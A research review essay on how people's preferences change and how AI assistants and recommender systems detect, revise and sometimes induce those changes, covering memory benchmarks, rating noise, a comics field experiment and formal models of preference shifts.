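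The full benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. Every question offers five replies, and if the preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference. Li and colleagues tested 25 models with the full history. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Models could score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which removed questions where the right reply looks best even without it.

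All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but the average gap was small, at 25.1% correct against 27.9%, so most of the difficulty is in finding and applying any preference at all. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. This excess comes mostly from the set of questions generated with OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. In the two sets generated with other models, it was 25.7% and 24.6%, close to chance. The gap in accuracy is better evidence of a general problem, because it was between 2.5 and 2.9 percentage points in all three sets.

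The gap persisted in shorter histories, widening to 5.7 points when Li and colleagues tested preferences within 14 days of the user last expressing them. Models also didn't seem to rely on how often each preference came up. The new preference came up more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories, but in two of the three sets, models did worse on those histories than on ones where the old preference was more frequent.

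The researchers then gave two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

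Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't help, so its length wasn't causing the models' errors. Adding one sentence that stated the change helped a lot, which suggests that the models often failed to infer the change from the event. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after reading that sentence, so it also had trouble matching a known preference to a reply. Some replies may have been ambiguous, since each model was right about 82% of the time when it read a single reply and had to name the preference it was written to fit.

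The models did worse with notes, even though their instructions were to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Retrieval didn't help either. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with a keyword search. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, compared with 22.1% expected from picking passages at random. A keyword search can miss that conversation because, for example, a remark about a fire shares few words with a request for confidence before a debate.

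### Remembering a preference and revising it

An assistant can fail to follow a person's preferences even if those preferences never change. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a benchmark of 100 simulated users with fixed preferences. Models followed preferences less well when users implied them instead of stating them, and when the conversation history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. For histories of the same length, scores were lower when most of the unrelated conversation came after the preference.

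A sentence reminding GPT-5 to consider the user's past preferences helped about as much as retrieval did at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval helped more at 247,000. Neither method checks whether a preference still holds, so if it has changed, both could make the assistant apply the old one more faithfully.

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models revise memories, starting from 2,500 real dialogues between people and chatbots. Each model received a set of memories and a new dialogue, and had to decide what to keep, add or modify. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong memories, and three others scored between 0.75 and 0.77. GPT-5.2 had also written the new dialogues, so this part of the benchmark is less natural than the rest and may favour GPT-5.2.

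Systems tend to use a memory once they have retrieved it, whether or not they should. Xiao and colleagues tested seven memory systems built on GPT-4.1 mini, and all of them were worse than GPT-4.1 mini alone at distinguishing real facts about a user from things the user had said while role-playing.

The way a user phrases a request can also lead an assistant to use an old preference. Chao and colleagues asked about each change in three ways. For the cyclist, they might ask whether the user still cycles to work, ask for a commute plan, or ask for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69% of the direct questions right and 55% of the open requests, but only 14% of the requests that assumed the old fact. GPT-5.4 scored 9%, 17% and 2%, respectively.

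Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, checks old memories when new information arrives instead of waiting for a question. It looks for entries the information might affect, including those on other subjects, and marks each as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. Using GPT-4o mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It answered about 90% of the direct questions correctly. On questions that assumed the old fact, it got at least 75% right, while GPT-4o mini alone got none. It scored only 32% to 43% on open requests, so it was better at rejecting an outdated assumption than at planning around the new situation.

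Notes can work well when many interactions reveal a change. In Jiang and colleagues' test of tracking changes, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% with its own notes, 73.1% with the full history and 56.9% with Mem0, a commercial memory system that uses retrieval. Notes did badly in *HorizonBench*, perhaps because the model often had to infer the change from a single event. The users in Jiang and colleagues' test reveal their changes through many likes, skips and messages, which are easier to summarise.

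### Ill this week, vegetarian from now on

A long-running assistant needs to distinguish temporary requests from lasting changes in preference. If it mistakes one for the other, it will keep suggesting plain soup for months to someone who wanted it only during a week of illness, or book a steakhouse for someone who recently said they are vegetarian from now on.

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark starts from over a million real social media interactions. To separate lasting preferences from short-term ones, they gave a possible preference 1 point for each explicit action that supported it, such as a like, and half a point for each implicit one, such as lingering on a post. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term interest needed 3. They treated a single contradiction as noise and repeated contradictions as a possible change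 in preference. Interests tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation could expire once it was over.

Repetition is a sensible cue for likes, but it is far too slow for plain statements. Users should not have to keep saying that they have become vegetarian. The wording of a statement is a better cue, since phrases like "this week" and "from now on" show whether the change is temporary. Many remarks include no such phrase, so the assistant has to estimate how long the cause of the change will last.

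The cyclist with the broken leg is a harder case, because they may like cycling as much as ever. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling for now but keep the preference for when the leg heals. None of CUPMem's four labels means "paused". *EvoMemState* (2026) handles a similar problem by linking a new preference to the old one and recording where each applies. When a musician asks for futuristic electronic sounds for a new track, the system ignores their earlier sample library for this task but doesn't delete it. *TransMem* (2026) stores each update as a record of the change itself, and had the best overall results on two benchmarks with both models tested.

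Even a preference that hasn't changed may not apply in every situation. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by placing the same request and valid preference in two situations, one where the assistant should apply the preference and one where it shouldn't. How long a memory should last can also depend on the person, and *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) tests whether a system learns this from each user's history.

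### When to ask again

If an assistant can't tell whether a preference still holds, it can ask. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a preference has a 3% chance of changing each month and never changes back. Then

chance that it is out of date after n months = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

After a year, this is about 31%. If acting on an outdated preference costs the person 10 and answering a question costs them 2, then asking pays when

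chance that it is out of date × 10 > 2

so the chance has to exceed 20%. It is 19.2% after seven months and 21.6% after eight, so the assistant should ask in month eight. Unlike discounting, this rule leaves the old preference at full strength until the person answers.

The assistant should ask sooner when a mistake would do more harm. If a mistake would mean a loss of 100, as a non-refundable booking might, the threshold is 2% and the assistant should ask after one month. It should never ask if the loss would be only 1, as with a song the listener can skip. The rule covers only the next decision. An answer that will guide five decisions is worth more, so the assistant could ask in month two. The added value is smaller if the person would correct the assistant after its first mistake.

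A constant 3% monthly chance of change is also unrealistic, because changes often follow events. In Li and colleagues' survey, 17.5% of events changed preferences, and those events changed an average of 2.61 of the six ratings. Any one rating therefore had about a 7.6% chance of changing per event, leaving out events that changed only one rating or all six. If such an event happens in month five, the chance that the preference is out of date rises from 14% to about 21%, and the assistant should ask then instead of waiting until month eight. The survey covered experiences people had planned for the next two weeks, so a bigger event such as a divorce or a diagnosis might justify asking at once. When little is happening in someone's life, a preference they have held for ten years probably has much less than a 3% chance of changing in a given month.

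The rule also doesn't account for how many other questions the assistant asks. An assistant that tracks 30 preferences and asks about each every eight months will ask 45 questions a year. If that is annoying enough to double the penalty for each question to 4, the threshold rises to 40% and the wait to 17 months. The assistant can reduce the annoyance by asking only when the answer matters, such as checking that someone is still vegetarian when it books their dinner.

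People also differ in how much they mind being asked. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can learn when a user wants them to ask, confirm or just act. The four simulated users, modelled on television characters, often wanted different things at work and at home. Each changed their preferences five times over four months, each time in response to something the assistant did. For example, someone might want to approve every message after the assistant sends one too early. Assistants with retrieval-based memory were no better at choosing the right behaviour than assistants with no memory. Those that kept notes in files did better, but they applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong.

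## Telling the causes of change apart

An assistant can ask whether someone still likes jazz, but the answer won't show why it differs from an earlier one. A drop in rating from 7 to 5 could come from discovery, satiation, drift, influence or stricter marking. It could also be noise, because people don't always give the same thing the same rating.

### How much ratings vary anyway

*I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) studied this noise in recommender data and found that the same user rates the same item differently on different occasions. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found 1,444 cases on the film site MovieLens where a member had rated a film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 but were identical only 49% of the time. Some of these members may have changed their minds between ratings,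 so the figures may combine noise with real change.

A shorter gap between repeated questions leaves less time for tastes to change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when slightly better. A person with fixed preferences who picks their favourite 80% of the time would also repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So this much inconsistency is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

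People answer hard questions less consistently. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. In the larger of their two studies, people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time when a pair was controversial, compared with at most 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair.

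A stability score like this doesn't distinguish noise from a change of mind. Someone who answers AABAAAABAA and someone who answers AAAAAAAABB both make their usual choice 80% of the time, but the second person seems much more likely to have changed their mind. Two Bs placed at random among ten answers would be the last two only once in 45 times. A learner should therefore record the dates of repeated answers as well as how many differ.

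Noise in ratings doesn't always average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes a labeller who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, the less consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. If a company hired a larger share of inconsistent labellers, its ratings could become more lenient without anyone changing their mind.

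Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating an item in a later session to find people who have no real opinion, and rewording it to find people who construct an opinion from the wording. But when they classified repeated items, they relied heavily on the items' content. They treated inconsistent scores for a greeting as a sign of no opinion, and inconsistent scores for a controversial question as a sign of a constructed one. Repeating an item can show that answers vary, but finding out why takes further evidence.

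Noise also makes it hard to choose between models of change by comparing how well they predict. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) compared three recommenders over several rounds of ratings and found that their ranking could change between rounds, even though the same users were rating the same items. A model of satiation might predict one set of ratings slightly better than a model of drift does, but predict the next set less well.

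### The comics field test

An experiment can go further by controlling what people see. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had online workers read 50 comics in under half an hour and rate each from 1 to 9. The researchers chose comics because people can read them quickly and mostly have no strong feelings about them beforehand. They analysed data from the 316 participants who passed the attention checks. Most chose their own comics or got recommendations from a bandit algorithm, but 78 read a fixed sequence with ten comics from each of five series.

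Of these 78 people, 40 read the series in rotation, one comic from each series at a time. The other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, so if enjoyment doesn't depend on what someone has just read, the two groups' average ratings for each series should be about the same.

Leqi and colleagues checked this with a permutation test. They pooled the participants, divided them at random into groups of 40 and 38, and recalculated the difference between the groups' averages. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one they observed. The table shows the average rating in rotation minus the average rating in blocks.

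| Series | Everyone | p-value for everyone | Light readers | Daily readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.290 | 0.025 | +0.784 | −0.394 |
| Gag | +0.132 | 0.275 | +0.635 | −0.556 |
| Political (conservative) | +0.445 | 0.004 | +1.274 | −0.694 |
| Office | +0.047 | 0.694 | +0.552 | −0.647 |
| Political (liberal) | +0.573 | below 0.001 | +1.475 | −0.664 |

Across all participants, three of the five differences were statistically significant by the researchers' standard. More strikingly, people who read comics daily rated every series higher in blocks, while people who read them less often rated every series higher in rotation.

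Light readers rated the office comics about half a point higher in rotation, while daily readers rated them more than half a point higher in blocks. The average difference across all readers is almost zero, so a service that looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter for these comics.

Satiation could explain the light readers' ratings, since ten comics in a row from one series would be tiring. Leqi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may satiate at different rates, or that light readers want variety because they are still exploring. Slower satiation would make the difference smaller for daily readers, but not reverse it. The reversal could mean that daily readers enjoy a series more as they read several of its comics in a row, or it could be chance.

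### How strong the evidence is

Chance is a bigger worry than the p-values suggest. Someone who rates everything generously gives ten generous ratings to each series, and these shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. But Leqi and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling individual ratings instead of people, which treats the ten as independent. They describe a permutation test that keeps each person's ratings together when shuffling, which would avoid the problem, but their reported p-values are almost exactly those implied by the margins based on individual ratings.

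A rough estimate from the participants' total scores puts the standard deviation of their average ratings at about 1.1 points, so the standard error for a difference between separate groups of 40 and 38 people is about 0.25. The published margins imply a standard error about half as large. With the larger standard error, the biggest pooled difference, 0.573, has a p-value of about 0.02, and the difference for family comics could easily be due to chance.

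The researchers also accepted a 10% risk of at least one false positive across the five series, instead of the usual 5%. At that level, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.02, so even the result for liberal political comics is borderline. At 5%, the result for family comics would not have been significant even with the published p-values.

The light readers' results are more reliable. With 23 light readers in one group and 22 in the other, the standard error is about 0.33. Their difference of 1.475 for liberal political comics is more than four times that. With only 17 and 16 daily readers, the standard error is about 0.38, and none of their five differences is twice as large. All five point the same way, but this adds little evidence because they come from the same people. A few generous raters among the 16 daily readers who read in blocks would raise all five averages at once. All these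 standard errors are probably too small, since people are likely to differ more over a single political series than over 50 assorted comics.

The comics varied in quality, but both groups read the same ones, so quality alone can't explain a difference between the groups' average ratings. The variation does make trends within a series hard to interpret. Everyone read each series in the same order, so a drop in ratings by the tenth comic could mean that readers were bored or that the tenth comic was weak.

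General fatigue is harder to rule out for any one series. In rotation, each series' comics are spread over the whole session, but in blocks the last series fills positions 41 to 50. If ratings fell by 0.02 with every comic read, the last series would score 0.36 lower in blocks than in rotation, even if nobody was specifically tired of that series. The first series would score about 0.36 higher. Fatigue that depends only on how many comics someone has read would affect the average across all five series equally in both orders, so it can't explain why light readers rated all five higher in rotation.

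Contrast effects could also change the ratings. A mild family comic may get a higher rating after a dull political one than after another family comic. If each rating shifts in proportion to how much better the comic is than the one before it, these gains and losses also nearly cancel out over 50 comics. So contrast could exaggerate the difference for one series, but raising all five would require a more complicated contrast effect.

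For light readers, the test is good evidence that ratings change, and satiation is a plausible cause. The pooled results and the daily readers' results are much weaker evidence.

### What each cause predicts

The comics test varied only the order. The causes are easier to tell apart when a learner also has data on what happens after a rest, after a first trial and without any exposure.

| Cause | After a rest | After a first trial | Without exposure | If the order changes |
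|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Stays at its new level | Can jump up or down, then settles | No change | Same end point, if the taste is fixed |
| Satiation | Recovers | Falls with further plays | No new decline | Lower in blocks than when spread out |
| Drift | Has no reason to return | No special effect | Changes anyway | No effect |
| Influence | May last or fade | Can grow with promotion | No change | Can depend on what came first |
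| Changed use of the scale | Depends on what else the person rated | Can shift other items' ratings too | Can change anyway | Depends on the items just before |
| Noise | Returns towards the usual rating | Varies around the usual rating | Varies around the usual rating | No consistent effect |

Noise alone can make ratings recover after a rest, though such a recovery looks like the clearest sign of satiation. Suppose a listener's ratings for a song vary around 6, and one day they happen to give it a 4. If the service then rests the song for a week, the next rating will probably be near 6, as it would have been without the rest. If a service rests songs only after bad ratings, rest will therefore seem to work even if nobody ever gets tired of anything. To avoid this, the service has to choose at random which songs to rest.

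First trials have a similar problem, because people choose what to try. MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen, and Chen and colleagues compared 551 of these guesses with the members' later ratings. The guesses were off by 0.61 stars on average, and their correlation with the later ratings was 0.69. This is lower than the 0.86 for repeat ratings, as one would expect if people learn something about whether they like a film by watching it. But the two figures come from different films and members, so the gap only roughly indicates how much people learn.

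Like the players in the fruit game, the members rarely tested their low guesses. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, compared with 0.6% of those they had expected to give one star. To measure discovery fairly, a researcher has to get people to try some things they don't expect to like.

### A small randomised test

Suppose a music service wants to know how four weeks of listening affect people who have hardly heard any jazz. It could divide them at random into three groups:

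1. The no-jazz group hears no jazz for four weeks.
2. The early group hears one jazz song a day for the first two weeks, then none for two weeks.
3. The late group hears no jazz for two weeks, then the same daily songs for the last two.

At the start and end, everyone rates the same short clips. Half are jazz, and half come from other genres that the service plays equally often to all three groups. Each listener gets the clips in a random order, so that contrast effects don't favour any group. Listeners also rate a few clips again a day or two later, which shows how much their ratings vary from day to day.

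The listeners should rate each clip as they hear it, because people are bad at remembering how much they enjoyed something. Soon after participants finished reading in the comics test, Leqi and colleagues asked them whether they had rated certain comics 5 or higher. Participants answered correctly only 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the group.

In an invented example, all three groups give jazz an average rating of 5.0 at the start. At the end, the no-jazz group gives it 5.3, the early group 6.2 and the late group 5.6.

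- The no-jazz group's ratings rose by 0.3 without any jazz from the service. This could be drift or a change in how people use the scale. If the other clips also rose by 0.3, a change in the scale is more likely.
- The early group ended 0.9 above the no-jazz group, two weeks after its last jazz song. This is the lasting effect of hearing jazz.
- The early group ended 0.6 above the late group. Both had heard the same songs, but only the early group had rested, so this is the effect of rest, and it points to satiation.

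The late group's rise of 0.6 combined a lasting gain of 0.9, an unrelated rise of 0.3 and a temporary drop of 0.6. If the service had tested only that group, it would have seen only the total and might have concluded that people were slowly warming to jazz. The right response to these changes would be to keep playing jazz, but less often.

The test doesn't have to be large. If listeners' average ratings vary as much as the comics readers' did, about 53 people in each group would give the service an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 210 in each group. The service would need fewer people if it compared each person's final rating with their first. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.86, like the repeat ratings on MovieLens, about 15 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of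 0.6. Fifteen is probably too few, because two weeks of jazz will affect some people more than others.

### What the test leaves mixed together

Two weeks may be too short a rest. If liking for jazz recovers as slowly as liking for the favourite songs in Redden's review, the early group will still be partly satiated at the end, and the test will underestimate both satiation and the lasting gain. The service could check by asking everyone to rate the clips again a month later.

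The extra clips can't separate stricter marking from a general loss of interest in music, since both lower every rating. Asking people to choose between jazz and another genre doesn't help, because a change that affects both genres equally leaves the choice the same. The service could check whether people also spend less time listening, though they might listen less because they are busy.

People may also have more experience than the service thinks. Chen and colleagues found 238 cases where a member said they hadn't seen a film they had rated at least a month, and typically about four years, earlier. Some people in the jazz test will have heard plenty of jazz and forgotten it, and others will hear it in cafés during the four weeks. Random assignment should spread these people evenly across the groups, but they make the effect of the service's own songs look smaller. Dropouts are a more serious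 problem, because if people who hate jazz leave the two groups that hear it, the remaining listeners will seem to have learned to like it. The service should therefore try to get final ratings from everyone it assigned, including those who stopped listening.

The test also measures group averages, which can hide opposite changes, as in the office comics example. To find out how one listener responds to a rest from jazz, the service could randomly assign weeks with and without jazz and compare that listener's ratings. This works for satiation, which wears off and can be measured again, but not for discovery, because a listener's first experience of jazz can't be repeated.

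Discovery and influence remain the hardest pair to separate, and either could explain the early group's lasting gain of 0.9. The service could learn more from the kind of test suggested earlier for evaluators whose criteria change. It would split the early group in two, play swing first to one half and bebop first to the other, and continue until everyone had heard the same songs. If each half still preferred the style it had heard first, even after a long rest, the service's choice of order would have shaped what they liked. But if the service had pushed both halves equally towards jazz, their preferences would match, and its influence would look like discovery.

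## When the system's own choices change what people like

A music service that plays a lot of jazz may make its listeners like jazz more. They then rate jazz more highly, and the service plays even more of it. Metal might have earned equally good ratings if the service had started with it, so good ratings for jazz don't show that it was the right choice.

A feedback loop like this can also hide a mistake, as it did when the learner overplayed a favourite song and then dropped it. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes a mathematical model in which a recommendation algorithm's wrong assumptions look correct because of the data it gathers.

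### A taste that moves towards what it is fed

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a person's taste by a list of numbers, p, and each item by a list of the same length, q. A listener might have 0.6 for jazz and 0.8 for metal. Their enjoyment of a song is p·q, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The squares in each list add up to 1, so enjoyment is always between −1 and 1. After each song, the taste changes:

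new p = p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled so that its squares add up to 1

The person's taste moves towards songs they enjoy and away from songs they dislike. The number η sets how impressionable they are.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the service keeps playing pure jazz, so q is 1 for jazz and 0 for metal. The listener's enjoyment of the first song is 0.6, which adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to their number for jazz. They now have 0.9 for jazz and 0.8 for metal. Rescaling turns these into 0.75 and 0.66, so one song has changed their favourite genre from metal to jazz.

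| Jazz songs heard | Liking for jazz | Liking for metal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

No real song changes a listener's taste that much, but a smaller η only slows the process. With η at 0.01, the favourite changes after 29 songs. The fall in liking for metal is harder to believe, because it comes entirely from the rescaling. A real listener can learn to love jazz without liking metal less. The model also has no satiation, so nobody tires of the song.

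In this model, regret is how far the listener's enjoyment of each song falls short of the maximum of 1. Total regret is about 0.92 if the service plays jazz forever and about 0.40 if it plays metal forever. Over a lifetime of listening, the listener therefore loses about half a song's worth more enjoyment if the service replaces their taste for metal than if it serves it. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising enjoyment is almost trivial here, since the service can repeat any item the person likes even slightly.

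They also describe a side effect they call mode collapse. If the service gives each person the item closest to their tastes from a small catalogue, people who started with slightly different tastes end up with the same tastes.

A service could instead try to leave the person's taste where it started. Dean and Morgenstern do this by choosing songs at random, with odds that make the pushes cancel out on average. For example, the service could pick with equal odds between two songs that mix jazz and metal, one with slightly more jazz than the listener prefers and the other with more metal by the same amount. Repeating the closest song wouldn't work, because the taste would gradually move to that song. Alternating at random between pure jazz and pure metal wouldn't work for our listener either. Equal odds would balance the pushes on average, but nothing would pull the taste back after a run of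 jazz.

The guarantee for this method assumes that people become less impressionable over time. If η stays constant, each random song keeps changing the person's taste, so it never fully settles. The service also has to know the person's starting taste, which it can learn only by playing songs that change it. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the service can still infer the starting taste from the person's reactions.

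### Menus and habits

Most services offer several items and let the person pick. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a system that shows a menu of k items out of n in each round. The person picks one with probability

P(item i chosen) = score of i / sum of the scores of every item on the menu

Each score depends on the person's memory, which is the share of their past choices that went to each item. Suppose an item's score is 0.2 + 0.8 × its share. Someone who has chosen jazz 50% of the time and metal 10% of the time gives jazz a score of 0.6 and metal a score of 0.28. Offered only those two, they pick jazz 68% of the time, which makes jazz more likely next time too.

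The system earns a payment for each choice, such as advertising revenue, and payments can change from round to round. Regret here therefore measures the money the platform loses, not the person's enjoyment.

The system can't be expected to match the best single item, because if someone likes everything equally and every menu has two items, no item can get more than half of their choices. Agarwal and Brown considered two other benchmarks and proved that regret against either one must grow in proportion to time, even if the system knows exactly how the person's scores respond to their history.

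The first is the best mix of choices the system could get from a person whose past choices are evenly spread. The proof uses a case like this one, where the catalogue is large and each menu has two items. For the first 500 rounds, only jazz earns the system a reward, which is 1 per choice. For the next 500, only metal does, and the reward is 22 per choice. The more jazz the person chooses, the less they like metal.

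With an evenly spread history, the person would choose equally between the two, so the benchmark earns 250 from jazz and 5,500 from metal. A real system can't earn that much, because the early jazz makes the person like metal less. If they choose jazz in half of the first 500 rounds, they will later choose metal at most three times in seven, and the total is at most about 4,960. The system does best by avoiding jazz, which earns about 5,500, or 250 less than the benchmark. In a game twice as long, the gap would be 500.

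The second benchmark is the best fixed mix of menus. Some menus do well in later rounds only if the system has shown them from the start, because the person needs time to form the habit. If the system starts with the menus that do best early on, it may later be too late to switch. Every past choice counts equally in the person's memory, so a habit built over 500 rounds takes hundreds more to dilute.

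The benchmark that works includes only the mixes of choices that the system can produce regardless of what the person has chosen before. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm has a regret of about T^(3/4) over T rounds against the best of these mixes. It first keeps the person's choices spread nearly evenly across items while it learns how their scores for the items respond to small changes in history. Then it picks menus to produce the mix with the highest reward. This works only if the person's behaviour near an even history reveals how they would behave after any other history, and if every item always has some chance of being picked.

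When people are willing enough to pick any item, the system can closely approximate every highly varied mix of choices. Agarwal and Brown see this as an argument for varied recommendations, since a person with a narrow history may be hard to steer back to a wider range of items. But the benchmark can be undemanding. With 100 items, an item the person dislikes may get only a few choices in every 100, however high its reward.

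### People who forget old choices

A person's habits are easier to change if recent choices affect them more than older ones do. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2023) model this by multiplying the weight of each past choice by a discount factor γ every round. A learner can use the same formula to discount old feedback, but here it describes the person's memory. With γ at 0.999, that memory covers about 1,000 choices.

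They also give a simple test for whether a mix of choices is possible at a given moment. For each item, the system calculates

menu time of i = k × (desired share of i / score of i) / (sum of desired share / score over all items)

The mix is possible only if no menu time is above 1. Suppose the target is for the person with scores of 0.6 and 0.28 to choose jazz and metal equally often from menus of two. Metal's menu time is 1.36, which roughly means it would have to appear on 136% of the menus, so the system can't produce this mix yet.

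It may be able to do so later, if the person's scores change. Agarwal and Brown studied people for whom familiarity generally increases liking, so that an item's score stays within a fixed factor of its share of recent choices, plus a small constant. With these people, the system can compete with almost any mix, including one where the person picks a single item nearly every time. If their memory covers about T^c choices, with c between 0 and 1, regret grows no faster than about

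T^(1 − c/2) + T^(1/2 + c/2)

The best value is c = 1/2, which gives T^(3/4) again. For a million rounds, this means a memory of about 1,000 choices. If the memory is much longer, the person changes too slowly for the system to lead them to a new habit in time. If it is much shorter, their scores change too fast for the system to measure.

If a person's memory stays short however long the game lasts, the system can use a cruder method. It puts one item on every menu and fills the other places with whatever the person has chosen least recently. Eventually, the person mostly chooses the promoted item. The system records what it earned, then repeats this with another item. This method has a regret of about T^(5/6) if payments change rarely enough. If familiarity doesn't generally increase liking, the best menu can depend on the exact order of the last few choices, and the system may be unable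 to find it in a realistic amount of time.

In *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024) treat the person's memory as a position that the system steers by choosing menus. They call a problem locally controllable if the system can keep the position where it is or move it to any nearby point in one round, though the possible moves may shrink near the edge. When this holds, the system can use a standard optimisation method to choose the next position, then work out which menu leads there.

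For recommendations, this lowers the regret from about T^(3/4) to about √T. However, the √T result assumes that the system knows more than any music service knows about its listeners. The system must know how the person's memory and scores change, and after each round it must learn what every possible choice would have earned.

### Predicting the change before deployment

These models describe how a system can change people's preferences, but they don't measure how much those preferences differ from what they would have been without it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to estimate this difference before a new recommender reaches any users.

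They start with records of what an existing recommender showed people and what they chose. They train a neural network to estimate each person's next preferences from their history. Nobody can observe those preferences directly, so the network learns by using them to predict the person's next choice, with a version of the Boltzmann rule. To test a new recommender, the researchers then repeat four steps:

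1. The network estimates the person's current preferences.
2. The new recommender picks a set of items to show.
3. The simulated person chooses one of them.
4. The program adds that choice to the history.

Many runs give a forecast of how preferences would change across the whole group of users.

The forecast needs something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues propose "safe shifts", meaning paths of preference that they trust not to be particularly harmful. One is that people keep their initial preferences. The other is the path people would follow if the recommender showed items at random, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a safe shift is

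sum over rounds of (enjoyment of the chosen item under the preferences the recommender produces − enjoyment of the same item under the safe preferences)

Suppose the new recommender leads a listener to a metal song, and their enjoyment of it is 0.9. If their enjoyment would have been only 0.3 after random recommendations, the song adds 0.6 to the distance.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose preferences changed according to a rule from economics. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item and another maximised it over the whole sequence. They also trained a penalised version of each, which gave equal weight to engagement under current, initial and random-path preferences. The table shows the average totals.

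| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-path preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next item, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Whole sequence, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised whole-sequence recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty fixed most of this but cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that cut slight, though a company might disagree. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

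Those results used the simulated people's true rule of change. When the researchers trained and judged the recommenders with the neural network's forecasts instead, the penalised one still scored higher. Its forecast sum was 15.15, close to the true 15.52, but the unpenalised one's was 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The forecast was therefore far too high for the recommender that changed people most, which is the one a company would most need to detect.

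Carroll and colleagues chose a simulation in which a recommender could do better by changing people's tastes, so their results don't show how often real recommenders do this. Their method also requires an assumption about how people choose, although it still worked when that assumption was moderately wrong. I don't think the name "natural preference shifts" is a reason to trust the random comparison more.

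Random recommendations expose people to things too, and exposure alone can make people like something more. The measure is also cautious by design, so if a service helps someone discover a love of jazz that random songs would never have revealed, that counts as a harmful change.

### Experiments with real people

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the person follows, for about seven weeks. The experiment measured political attitudes, which may not change in the same way as tastes in music.

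About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those assigned to switch to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and views on current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party didn't change detectably.

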